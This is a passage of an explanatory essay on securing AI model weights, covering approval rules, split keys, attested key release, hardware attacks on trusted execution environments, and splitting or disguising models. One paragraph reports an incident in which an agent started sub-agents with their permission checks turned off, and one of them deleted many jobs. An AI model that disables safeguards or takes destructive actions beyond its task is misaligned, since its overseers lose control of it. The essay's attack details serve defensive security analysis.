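Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. Anthropic supports this rule by limiting how fast data can leave sensitive environments, making staff with privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour, and rejecting sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. The August report still lists two-party approval among ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that readers can't tell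 which six.

Anthropic does not claim that these controls stop every insider. It excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its current protections must withstand, and defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. A second employee would be reviewing these same people's requests. The approval rule probably still deters some of them, but Anthropic is right not to promise more. It also excludes states that use novel attacks, and says that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

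OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar system, in which researchers request access through an internal service called AccessManager. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires unless someone renews it. OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights, along with detailed logging and encryption "at rest and in transit". The phrase covers stored files and files moving across a network, but not weights in use.

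Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the company raised its standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds to RAND's SL2 measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Requiring several people to approve access to weights is an obvious measure against insiders, but outsiders can't tell from the security level alone whether one employee can still access them without anyone else's approval.

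Anthropic and OpenAI describe approval systems, which are weaker than a split key in one respect. In an approval system, the decryption key can exist whole, with software controlling its use. Anyone who can change that software, or the records it checks, may be able to bypass the second person's approval. With a split key, that person would still need the other shares. OpenAI reduces this weakness by requiring several people to approve changes to the code that runs its infrastructure.

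The number of possible approvers also matters. Suppose 50 employees can request or approve access, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that an attacker controls at least two of them is about 9%. That is far lower than the 39% chance of controlling at least one, but higher than the 1% chance of compromise if one such employee held the whole key. A developer should keep the list of approvers short for the same reason that it limits the number of vetted users.

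Approvers can also become careless. In the February report, Anthropic describes how its employees review commands proposed by Claude Code, its programming agent. The reviews appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never see one. Requests for weights should be rarer and get more attention, but an approver who has accepted 500 legitimate requests in a row may still not read the next one closely. A developer could test this by occasionally inserting a fake request that the approver should reject.

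AI agents complicate the requirement for a second person's approval, because an agent with an approver's permissions could accept a request that the approver never saw. Requiring each approver to touch a hardware key would make this much harder. The August report describes an incident that involved no weights but shows how agents can bypass permission checks. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

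### The Clipper chip and its two escrow agents

The best-known attempt to split keys between institutions began in April 1993, when the White House announced the Clipper chip. The chip encrypted telephone calls, but it also let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Every chip had its own 80-bit key. The government would split a copy of each key into two full-length parts and give one to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury Department, so that neither could recover the key alone.

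The split itself was sound, since neither part alone revealed anything about the key. The agents' independence was more doubtful, because both were in the executive branch and ultimately answered to the same president. The arrangement could therefore reassure someone worried about a dishonest clerk, but not someone worried about the government as a whole.

The chip failed for a different reason. At the start of a call, it sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the call's key. Investigators could use the serial number to request the two parts of the chip's key and decrypt the call. To stop users from removing the field, the receiving chip would not work unless the field contained a valid 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data.

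In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer submitting random fields would find one that passed after about that many attempts on average. This took around 42 minutes on the prototype hardware Blaze tested. The user could then make a call with the chip's full encryption, and investigators would find nothing useful in the field.

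Blaze's attack bypassed the escrow system with less than an hour of computer time. It did not use the escrow agents' shares, so the careful protection of those shares could not stop it. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996.

A split key can fail to protect model weights if there is an easier way to get them. A researcher may have a readable copy on another cluster, or an automatic backup may have saved the file before anyone encrypted it. Before choosing custodians, a developer should list every place where readable weights exist and every account that can reach them.

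### Sharing a key among governments

Several governments could share custody of a powerful model by holding shares of its key. This would be most useful if they feared that one of them, or the developer, might use the model against the others. Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for groups of mutually suspicious people with conflicting interests, because the threshold can be set so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block the action.

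Some participants can hold more shares than others. Suppose a host country gets two shares, four other countries get one each, and decryption requires four shares. The host then needs the agreement of two other countries, while the other four can decrypt the model together without the host. If the host and any one other country refuse, the remaining three cannot decrypt it.

The internet already depends on an international quorum. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, uses a master signing key to certify the top level of the domain name system. It keeps the key in hardware security modules at two American sites. Seven volunteers from different countries hold cards, and any five of them can help ICANN recover the key from a backup if the modules fail. Even this careful system has had practical problems, such as in February 2020, when ICANN had to postpone a signing ceremony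 because the lock on a safe would not open.

Custody of a model would be harder because using the key releases the weights themselves. After the first decryption, the host country could copy them from the servers and never ask for another key share. ICANN's key stays inside its modules and produces only signatures, which are meant to be public. The dual-key control under which Canada accepted American nuclear warheads in 1963 also avoided this problem, since neither country could have duplicated a warhead by opening it once.

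The governments would also have to trust that no other copy existed. Training produces readable weights long before anyone encrypts the finished file, and holding a share of the key cannot prove that the developer deleted every earlier version. Inspectors could look for copies during training, but one removed before they arrived would be very hard to find.

Through OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI works with governments to build AI infrastructure abroad, but the company keeps control. Its description of the program's security promises that no individual or entity will get access to its models or information systems "without our direct approval". This is simpler than requiring a quorum of governments and much faster in an emergency. A partner country gets a data center on its territory, but no share of the key that would let it decrypt a model or stop OpenAI from decrypting one.

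A partner that held a share could refuse to help load the model in the future, but refusing would not erase weights already in a server's memory. Before releasing the key, the custodians would therefore need to decide which machines may receive it and obtain evidence that those machines were running the agreed software.

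## Releasing the key only to approved hardware

Some customers want to run a powerful model on their own machines. A bank may want to keep its records in the building, and a government may insist on a data center inside its borders. The developer wants to sell to these customers, but they could copy the weights even if the license forbids it.

With attested key release, the customer stores only an encrypted model, and a key service sends the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment running software that the developer has approved. This is a form of confidential computing, which uses such hardware to protect data while a program is working on it. Cloud customers usually buy confidential computing to hide their data from the company that runs the machine, but here the customer runs the machine and the hardware has to hide the model from them.

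### From measurement to key

*Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, an engineering post by Confidential AI, which sells the technique, describes the steps for a licensed model. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the customer, and gives the key and a release policy to a key broker, the server that decides who gets the key.

When the customer starts the model, the processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the rest of the machine's software can't read. As the software loads, the processor calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of it. The broker sends a random challenge that works only once, so the customer can't record a valid answer and replay it later. The processor signs the challenge and the measurement with a secret key, and the manufacturer's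 certificates show that this key belongs to a genuine processor.

A verifier, often part of the broker, checks the signature and compares the measurement with the policy. If both checks pass, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this virtual machine can read it, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its own memory. A customer who changes the software or its startup settings still has the encrypted file but gets no key.

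The developer has to trust someone at every step:

| Step | Whom the developer trusts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chip measures the software | The chip maker, for the processor and its firmware | Altered software gets the approved measurement |
| The chip signs the measurement | The chip maker, for keeping the signing key secret | A thief signs false evidence |
| The verifier compares it with the policy | The policy's author and the verifier's operator | Unsafe software is on the approved list |
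| The broker sends the key | The broker's operator | An insider sends the key to someone else |
| The software runs the model | The software's author | The program writes readable weights to a disk |

Security depends on the judgment of whoever writes the policy as well as on the cryptography, because a measurement identifies a program but can't show that it is safe. As the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out, approving a program that can export weights doesn't remove that function, so someone has to review the software before adding its measurement to the list.

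A launch measurement also leaves out any software that starts later. Confidential AI found that two different programs on the same machine produced identical attestations, because the chip had measured only the system underneath them. Either program could have fetched the other's secrets, so the company had to build a separate way of identifying each one.

A policy can also preserve the developer's safeguards. If the approved software includes safety classifiers, the customer can't remove them without changing the measurement and losing the key. But the developer can no longer monitor traffic for suspicious patterns unless the software sends logs back, and a customer that insisted on keeping its records on site will probably refuse to allow that.

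### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for these policies. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that the manifest "protects the model from the customer" (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

The manifest is a signed file that accompanies the model. It identifies the exact weights, lists the measurements of the software that may receive the key, and specifies what evidence the hardware must supply, including GPU evidence if the policy requires it. Both the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, sign the policy. The custodian could be a quorum of the kind that holds a split key.

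The broker records in advance which manifest it will accept, because a customer could write a more permissive one and validly sign it with their own keys. It also checks that the evidence is fresh and that nobody has revoked the chip's certificates. The evidence includes a temporary public key from the virtual machine, which the broker uses to encrypt the model's key. Someone who passes along another machine's evidence should therefore receive a key they can't decrypt.

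OPAQUE's public demonstration covers much less than this. In an example that Siddique ran for the Agentic AI Foundation, the broker released a key when it received the approved measurement and refused when it received a different one. Ordinary software had fabricated the evidence for both requests. The key was a placeholder, and the example included no weights to decrypt, no trusted execution environment and no encrypted delivery of the key. It shows that the broker applies its rule correctly, which is the easiest part of the scheme to get right.

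The standard's 91 published tests have the same limits. According to Pogorelec, they check the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the parts work together. However, Microsoft and Google guard their buildings, so the runs don't show that the standard works for a customer who keeps the server in a back room, as it is supposed to.

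### Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips

Large models run mainly on GPUs, so protecting only the central processor (CPU) would leave the weights exposed most of the time they are in use. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell chips. Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machine on the CPU, and encryption covers both the connection to the GPU and the connections between GPUs. The developer receives separate evidence from the CPU and the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after all the evidence passes.

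According to that paper, the weights are protected the entire time, including in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, where the chip's access control restricts which programs can read them. Encrypting this memory would slow the GPU down too much, because it uses the weights at every step of its work. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, which makes it much harder to tap than the removable memory modules beside a CPU. But a flaw in Nvidia's access control would expose the unencrypted weights.

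AI developers have so far marketed this technology mostly as a way to protect customers' privacy. In September, the Canadian developer Cohere announced that its Model Vault service would hide customers' data from both Cohere and cloud providers (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves the model so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

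Publishing the software would help with weight custody too. A bank asked to run a sealed program next to its most sensitive records has good reason to want to know what the program does. If the developer publishes the code and a repeatable way to build it, the bank can calculate the measurement itself and confirm that the sealed program matches. Outside reviewers can also check the code for ways the weights could leak.

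### Attacks with the machine on a bench

Researchers have published at least four attacks since 2025 that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a processor and a memory module. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In 2025, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham carried out an attack called Battering RAM with equipment that cost less than 50 euros. WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost about $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

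Both worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5, the current type, in *TEE.fail*. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker could tamper with DDR5 memory as well as read it.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under 50 euros | Limited access to the motherboard | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
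| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Physical access to the server | An Intel signing key, and forged attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Second-hand lab equipment | About three minutes, plus control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, and a pass from Nvidia's attestation for unprotected GPU work |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | One brief visit, plus control of the machine's software | On Intel TDX, a protected machine's memory and forged attestations |

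The $159 excludes labor and development, but the DDRop team has published its designs and code, so later attackers have much less to develop. TEE.fail and DDRop both require control over the server's software, which a visiting technician would struggle to get but a customer who owns the server already has.

For key release, DDRop's ability to forge measurements matters more than its ability to read memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a trusted one, and Intel's hardware signed the false measurement as genuine. A broker that relied on this evidence would send the model's key to the attacker. TDX has an optional, stricter mode that prevents DDRop from reading another virtual machine's memory, but the researchers could still forge the measurement in that mode.

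A stolen signing key is also worse because the thief can use it away from the chip it came from. Someone could buy a genuine server, extract its key, and then send a remote broker false evidence, with a valid signature, about a machine that doesn't exist. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting evidence only from a list of approved individual chips. A thief would then have to extract the key from one of those chips. A dishonest customer could still do this, because they already have one.

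Neither AMD nor Intel promised to stop the TEE.fail attack. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel (2025) likewise said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

This position is reasonable for a cloud company's server behind guards and locked doors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that such machines resist physical attacks better, and notes that fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor. But for a model on a customer's premises, the chip makers have excluded the attacker the developer is worried about.

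*TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organization's endorsement to the attestation, so that a cloud provider, for example, could vouch that a particular machine is one of its own. The developer would be trusting the provider's guards as well as the chip, which seems reasonable when the developer mainly distrusts the customer. A government that insists on a data center inside its borders might accept one run by an independent local company, and the developer would not have to hand the machine over to the government.

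### Attacks through software alone

Attested key release works much better against a remote thief. Someone who breaks into the customer's network and copies the model file gets only the encrypted version. Even a thief who takes over the server's operating system shouldn't be able to read the weights, because they are in memory that the operating system can't read.

Several attacks in 2026 weakened that second protection on AMD processors without physical access to the machine. In September, *Mior* (2026) showed that malicious software in control of a server could read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, showed that privileged software could recover a confidential virtual machine's data from inside the processor. The customer already controls the server, but a remote thief would have to take control of it before using either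 attack.

When a chip maker fixes a flaw of this kind, the developer can change the policy to require the new firmware. This may not work if the attacker has the seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted this seed from an older generation of AMD server chips, using software alone. A chip whose seed has leaked can appear to have been updated when it hasn't, so the developer would have to stop accepting those chips altogether.

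Attested connections, which are supposed to end at a genuine protected machine, have a separate weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine while the client still saw evidence from the legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages.

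The Weight Custody Manifest encrypts the model's key to a public key inside the evidence, which should defeat a simple relay attack. But the public demonstration omitted this step, among others, and the seven failures Sardar reported are a good reason to test it on real hardware before trusting it with weights.

### What the scheme is worth

The three-cost formula gives very different results for a remote thief and the owner. As an invented example, suppose a remote thief would have to spend $5 million to get the weights out of a protected server, while the owner could do it for $100,000, mostly for a hardware specialist's time and a spare machine. The barrier is then worth at most $100,000 against the owner.

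This protection may be enough for a specialized commercial model. A well-known bank would risk a lawsuit and its reputation by copying a model it can license cheaply, and the attack requires a specialist and an interposer, so nobody would do it by accident or on impulse. The protection is not enough for a locked capability that a state or a rich criminal group wants, because they would readily pay $100,000 and would need to succeed only once to have the capability permanently. The scheme is meant to let the developer trust the hardware instead of the customer's promise, but if the customer can physically tamper with the machine, the developer is still largely relying on that promise. If the developer kept part of the model from the customer, there would be less to steal.

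If the developer does use the scheme, it should choose customers as carefully as it would for a trusted access program, because every additional site is another place where someone could open a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people other than the owner who might do this, such as rogue technicians, anyone who handles the equipment in transit, and authorities who can legally compel access.

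### Leases and revocation

A developer can cut off an account on its own service within minutes. Revoking a key that has already reached a customer's machine is harder, because the machine has the key and the decrypted weights and no longer needs the broker. The broker can refuse to send the key again, but that has no effect until the machine restarts.

The usual remedy is a lease, which lets the software use the key for a limited time. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the software must renew its authorization on a schedule. If the authorization lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key. The developer can therefore withdraw a model by refusing the next renewal, for instance after a breach of contract.

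The developer can also demand new evidence at each renewal. Das (2026) points out in *Beyond Attestation*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, that systems normally check attestation when a session begins and not at each later release of information. A server that passed in January might still be running in June with a flaw that researchers published in March. If every renewal requires a fresh attestation, the developer can insist on the repaired firmware within one lease.

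Shorter leases make revocation faster but outages more disruptive. If the developer revokes access at a random moment during a 24-hour lease, the model runs for another 12 hours on average. With a one-hour lease, it runs for another 30 minutes. But if the software renews halfway through each lease, the model can keep running through a broker failure of up to 12 hours on the 24-hour lease, and only 30 minutes on the one-hour lease. A hospital would probably need the longer lease. For a model that can write exploits, the shorter one seems right, with several brokers in different places to make an outage less likely.

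The software also needs a clock that the customer can't change, since setting the time back could extend the lease indefinitely. Wiping is also difficult to confirm. The Agentic AI Foundation article warns that a program can record that it has given up a key without erasing it from memory. The software also has to erase the decrypted weights, which would remain if it wiped only the key.

All of this works only while the approved software is in control. An owner who has broken the hardware protection and can copy one gigabyte per second could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes, which is shorter than even the one-hour lease. Refusing to release the key after that has no effect on the copy. The developer can still protect later versions by encrypting each one with a new data key, so a customer who loses approval keeps, at worst, the version they already had.

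## Withholding part of the model

A developer can keep part of the model on its own server, or inside a small protected chip, so that someone who breaks open the customer's machine gets an incomplete model. How much this helps depends on how hard the missing part is to replace.

Developers can split a model in two ways. They can withhold part of the computation, so that the public part doesn't run properly alone. This protects the whole model from being copied by customers who are allowed to use it. Or they can withhold the part that holds one ability, such as writing exploits, so that the public part runs well without it. This protects that ability from people who are allowed to have the rest of the model.

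The two parts of a split model together have all its abilities, so splitting the computation doesn't limit what a customer can ask for. The developer still has to gate the locked capability separately.

### Permission for every request

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes the downloadable model a developer would ideally want, one that is open-access, monetizable and loyal (OML). Anyone could run the model on their own machine, but the owner could charge for each use, and the model would work properly only for uses the owner permits.

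To get an answer, the user's software would calculate a short code from the request and send it to the owner. The owner would sign the code with a secret key to produce a permission token valid only for that request. Without a valid token, the model would give a bad answer.

Such a scheme has two security goals. The first, resistance to extraction, means that someone who has the model and a limited number of tokens can't turn it into a copy that answers new requests equally well without tokens. The second, resistance to forgery, means that the same person can't make a working token for a new request.

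In the simplest design, the program checks the owner's signature and then runs the model. This meets only the second goal, because the customer has the program and can delete the check and run the model anyway, however strong the signature is. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner has to entangle the check with the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would destroy what the model has learned.

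Provably, no scheme for withholding part of a model can be perfect, because an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens can always reconstruct the model's behavior from its answers. For a more realistic attacker, the number of answers that is enough to copy the model grows with the inverse square of the error the attacker will accept, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to limit the number of tokens even if nobody can break the check.

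Fully homomorphic encryption could meet both goals. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a customer could run an encrypted model and the owner would decrypt only the approved answers. But according to Cheng and colleagues, it often makes computation take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take from nearly three hours to more than eleven days.

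The version they actually built, OML 1.0, gives up on preventing misuse and tries to detect it afterward. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that offer the model to the public have to report every use and put down a deposit. Inspectors then send fingerprint questions to these public services. If a service gives the secret response but has no record of permission for that request, the company loses its deposit. If a company hides a fraction α of its requests, the chance that n fingerprint questions catch it is

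P = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If a company hides 10% of its requests, 50 questions have a 99.5% chance of exposing it. Cheng and colleagues could embed around a thousand fingerprints in a model of about seven billion weights with little loss of accuracy.

This is a reasonable way to collect license fees, but it does very little to protect a locked capability, because a criminal who runs the model at home offers no public service for inspectors to query. Even in the ideal version of OML, if the code sent to the owner hides the request, the owner can't see whether it is dangerous and must decide based on who is asking. A code that reveals the request would take away the customer's privacy, which was a main reason to run the model locally.

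### Splitting every calculation

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a method from Microsoft, splits a model between the owner's secure machine and a cheap machine that an attacker may control completely. It is designed to keep most of the model's value on the secure machine while doing very little of the computation there.

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites an n-by-n matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, sorted from the most to the least important:

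W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

Each u and v is a list of n numbers, and σ gives the size of the piece. SLIP keeps the most important pieces of selected matrices on the secure machine and exposes the others. An owner who keeps 40 pieces of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix stores about 330,000 numbers instead of almost 17 million and does about 2% of the arithmetic.

The machines have to exchange results as they go, and an attacker could use these to work out the hidden pieces, so the secure machine adds a random mask to each result. Suppose, again counting modulo 17, that the result is 5 and the mask is 9. The exposed machine sees 14, which is equally likely whatever the true result is. If it then multiplies by 3, it gets 8. The secure machine has calculated in advance that the mask will become 10, so it subtracts 10 from 8 and gets 15 modulo 17, which is 3 times the true result.

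The mask has to be new each time. If the secure machine used 9 again to hide a result of 7, the exposed machine would receive 16, which would reveal that the two results differ by 2. Reusing masks would save computation, because preparing each one takes about as much arithmetic as the multiplication it protects, although the secure machine can do this ahead of time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in systems that prepare their noise in advance.

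Refael and colleagues call SLIP provably secure, and a companion paper, *SLIP-SEC* (2025), develops the proofs. The proofs cover the messages between the machines but don't establish that the exposed weights are useless. Refael and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis, which they test by fine-tuning the exposed part. They report that fine-tuning restored only some of the model's performance, and that the owner can reduce the risk by exposing less. An attacker with a similar public model might do better by using that model's most important pieces to replace the missing ones.

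Keeping part of the model on the owner's server makes revocation much easier than with a lease, because the owner can stop answering requests. But each protected step adds delay. If ten steps each need a 20-millisecond round trip, every token takes at least a fifth of a second. SLIP also gives the user's input to both machines, so a bank would have to send its records to the developer even if it wanted to keep them in the building.

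### Keeping back whole layers

A language model processes text in dozens of layers, so an alternative is to hide one or more complete layers. Researchers working on small models tried protecting only the last layer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, found that this fails for large language models, because an attacker can query the model and use its answers to train a replacement for the missing layer. They recommend protecting the first few layers instead.

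Withholding a single layer gives weak protection because the attacker already has all the others, in working order, and only has to find one that fits. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) reviewed five years of designs that divide a neural network between protected hardware and an ordinary GPU. Different designs protected the last layers, the first layers, a random selection from the middle, or the weights with the largest values. The review found such designs less safe than commonly believed.

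Its fifth group protected only the steps that involve no matrix multiplication, and disguised the weights in all the others. Most later work on language models follows this approach because it saves so much time. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying by the weights accounts for about 66% of the arithmetic in a language model, and comparing tokens with each other accounts for another 25%. The protected chip can leave both to the GPU and do the rest itself. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports that one such design took 1.49 times as long as an unprotected model, compared with 112 times for running everything inside the protected chip.

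### How a public relative gives the weights away

The chip disguises a matrix before sending it to the GPU. It might shuffle the columns and multiply each by a secret number. The GPU multiplies the user's data by the disguised matrix, and the chip unshuffles and rescales the result.

Wang and colleagues showed how to undo this when the private model was fine-tuned from a public one. Companies often build private models this way, and fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Suppose a column of the public model begins with 3 and 4, and fine-tuning changes these to 3.1 and 4. The chip then multiplies the column by 10 and moves it to another position. The attacker sees 31 and 40, still in nearly the same ratio as 3 and 4. Because each column has hundreds of numbers, a close match is almost certainly the right one.

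The attacker matches every column this way, estimates the secret multipliers and fine-tunes the result on a dataset less than 1% the size of the original training set. Against earlier disguises, the stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made only by querying the model, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no disguise.

Wang and colleagues proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret column to each of the others. This changes the ratios, and it stopped their own attack almost completely. They argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounts to recovering secret numbers from slightly wrong equations, a problem called "learning with errors" that cryptographers believe is very hard.

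ArrowCloak lasted about a year, until *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out in August 2026 that the argument for its security ran in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues had rewritten their scheme to look like learning with errors, a hard problem. To prove the scheme secure, they would have had to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors.

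Liu and colleagues then broke this disguise. Every column contains some multiple of the same secret column, so an attacker can estimate the shared part by examining all the columns together. In a model such as BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, subtracting the shared part removes one of the 768 dimensions, leaving 767 for matching. The attack needed only the disguised weights and the related public model, without queries or training data. It matched at least 99.92% of the columns in every test. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

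Adding more secret columns helped, but it also required more arithmetic. The rebuilt BERT model still agreed with the original 95.5% of the time with 64 secret columns, but only 48% of the time with 512, which is no better than guessing because the test has only two possible answers. For a square matrix 768 numbers wide, removing 512 secret columns takes about a third more arithmetic than multiplying by the original matrix, so the chip would do less work if it did the whole multiplication itself.

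In September, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the problem extends well beyond ArrowCloak. They found that seven published disguises, including LoRO, draw on the same four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a few shared columns. Six use only one operation, and ArrowCloak combines three. They attacked five of the disguises and a combination of all four operations.

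| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| The weights with no disguise | 91.1% |
| The disguised weights | About 90% |
| No weights, only the public relative and a little data | 62.5% |

Some of these schemes change the disguise regularly so that an attacker can't study one version for long. This turned out to help the attacker, who can compare several disguised versions of the same matrix and separate what changes from what stays the same.

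The tested models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and the tasks were simple, such as judging whether a review is positive. The ability to write exploits would be much harder to restore from an imperfect copy. However, in the model where Zhou and colleagues checked each step, the attack recovered the hidden parts of the disguise almost perfectly, so there is little reason to expect size alone to protect a larger model.

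Zhou and colleagues propose a new disguise that mixes columns and rows together. It reduced the attacker's average accuracy to about 62%, no better than the attacker would do without any weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, which they didn't adapt to the new disguise, and they say they don't claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack its designers anticipated.

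The speed advantage is also less impressive in their prototype. One block of BERT-base took about 900 milliseconds, and the GPU spent only five of them calculating. Nearly all the rest went on disguising data, moving it and recovering the results. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) says that schemes with security guarantees are generally slow and the efficient ones insecure. It proposes a scheme meant to be both secure and fast, but the history of this field is a good reason to wait for other people to attack it before relying on it.

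A developer that trains its own model from scratch has an advantage over the companies in these experiments, because its model has no public relative unless the developer publishes one. It should therefore avoid releasing the weights of an early version and later selling a disguised version of the same model. Having no public relative is a partial defense, because Zhou and colleagues need the relative only for the last stage of their attack. They can line up the columns and remove the shared ones without it.

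In a data center, most of this is now unnecessary because the entire model can run inside Nvidia's protected GPUs. Disguised weights are still of interest for phones, laptops and older servers. A developer could use them to discourage casual copying of a commercial model, but should assume that a determined attacker will get the weights.

### A model that nobody holds whole

Several organizations could also run a model together without any of them having all the weights. They could use secure multiparty computation, a general cryptographic method that applies the idea of a split key to the calculation. Suppose a weight is 7, and one organization holds 12 while another holds −5. To multiply the weight by 3, they each multiply their own share by 3, getting 36 and −15. The results add up to 21, and neither organization has learned the weight. Real systems use random shares and modular arithmetic,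 so one share reveals nothing about the weight.

Multiplying by a known number is easy, but many other steps in a language model require the organizations to exchange messages. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion weights. It would have to be 15,000 times as fast to match a chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second. Newer systems may be considerably faster, but they are still far from that speed.

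In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs much less computation but gives weaker protection. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that wants volunteers to train large models together over the internet and share the income. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and can read only those weights. But someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage.

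To prevent this, the system keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies by 6 and the next by 20, so that together they multiply by 120. The system doubles the first number and halves the second, which gives 12 and 10. Later it multiplies the first and divides the second by 5, which gives 60 and 2. The product is always 120. But someone who saved the 6 at the start and joins the next stage when it holds the 2 will get a product of 12 instead of 120.

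In a real model, large random matrices replace the 2 and the 5. For the model that Long and colleagues used to measure overhead, an attacker would have to guess a matrix of about four million numbers to make two old pieces fit together. Participants know the most recent change to their own stage, so the system makes newcomers wait until at least two changes have passed.

Changing the weights adds little overhead. On a model with about a billion weights, doing so every 30 seconds added 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. During training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time and under 1% to memory use. Long and colleagues simulated everything on a single machine, so these figures exclude the much larger overhead of running a model across the internet.

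The protection depends heavily on the attacker's share of the network. If the attacker controls a fraction p of the computers, and the system keeps R copies of each of S stages, the approximate chance of collecting a matching set during T changes is

P = (T − 2)(3pR)ˢ

If there are ten stages with five copies of each, an attacker who has 1% of the computers and keeps rejoining for a year has about a 0.6% chance of getting the model. With 2%, the expected number of successes is about six, so the attacker would almost certainly get it. Using 20 stages would reduce the chance to less than 0.01%. A state that could rent many computers under false names would be a serious threat to a small network.

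Long and colleagues also tested an attack that collects every stage at different times and repairs the mismatched model by fine-tuning. The repair took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train the same model from scratch. This is far better protection than any of the disguises achieved, although the mismatched pieces could still save the attacker up to 40%. If the ratio held for large models, an attacker would have to spend around $60 million to repair a model that cost $100 million to train.

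But a model that nobody can copy is also hard to inspect or switch off. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their system could help people host harmful services without fear of a takedown. Anyone who can send requests to the system can also use the locked capability, unless the participants agree on an access gate.

### Steering an ability into removable weights

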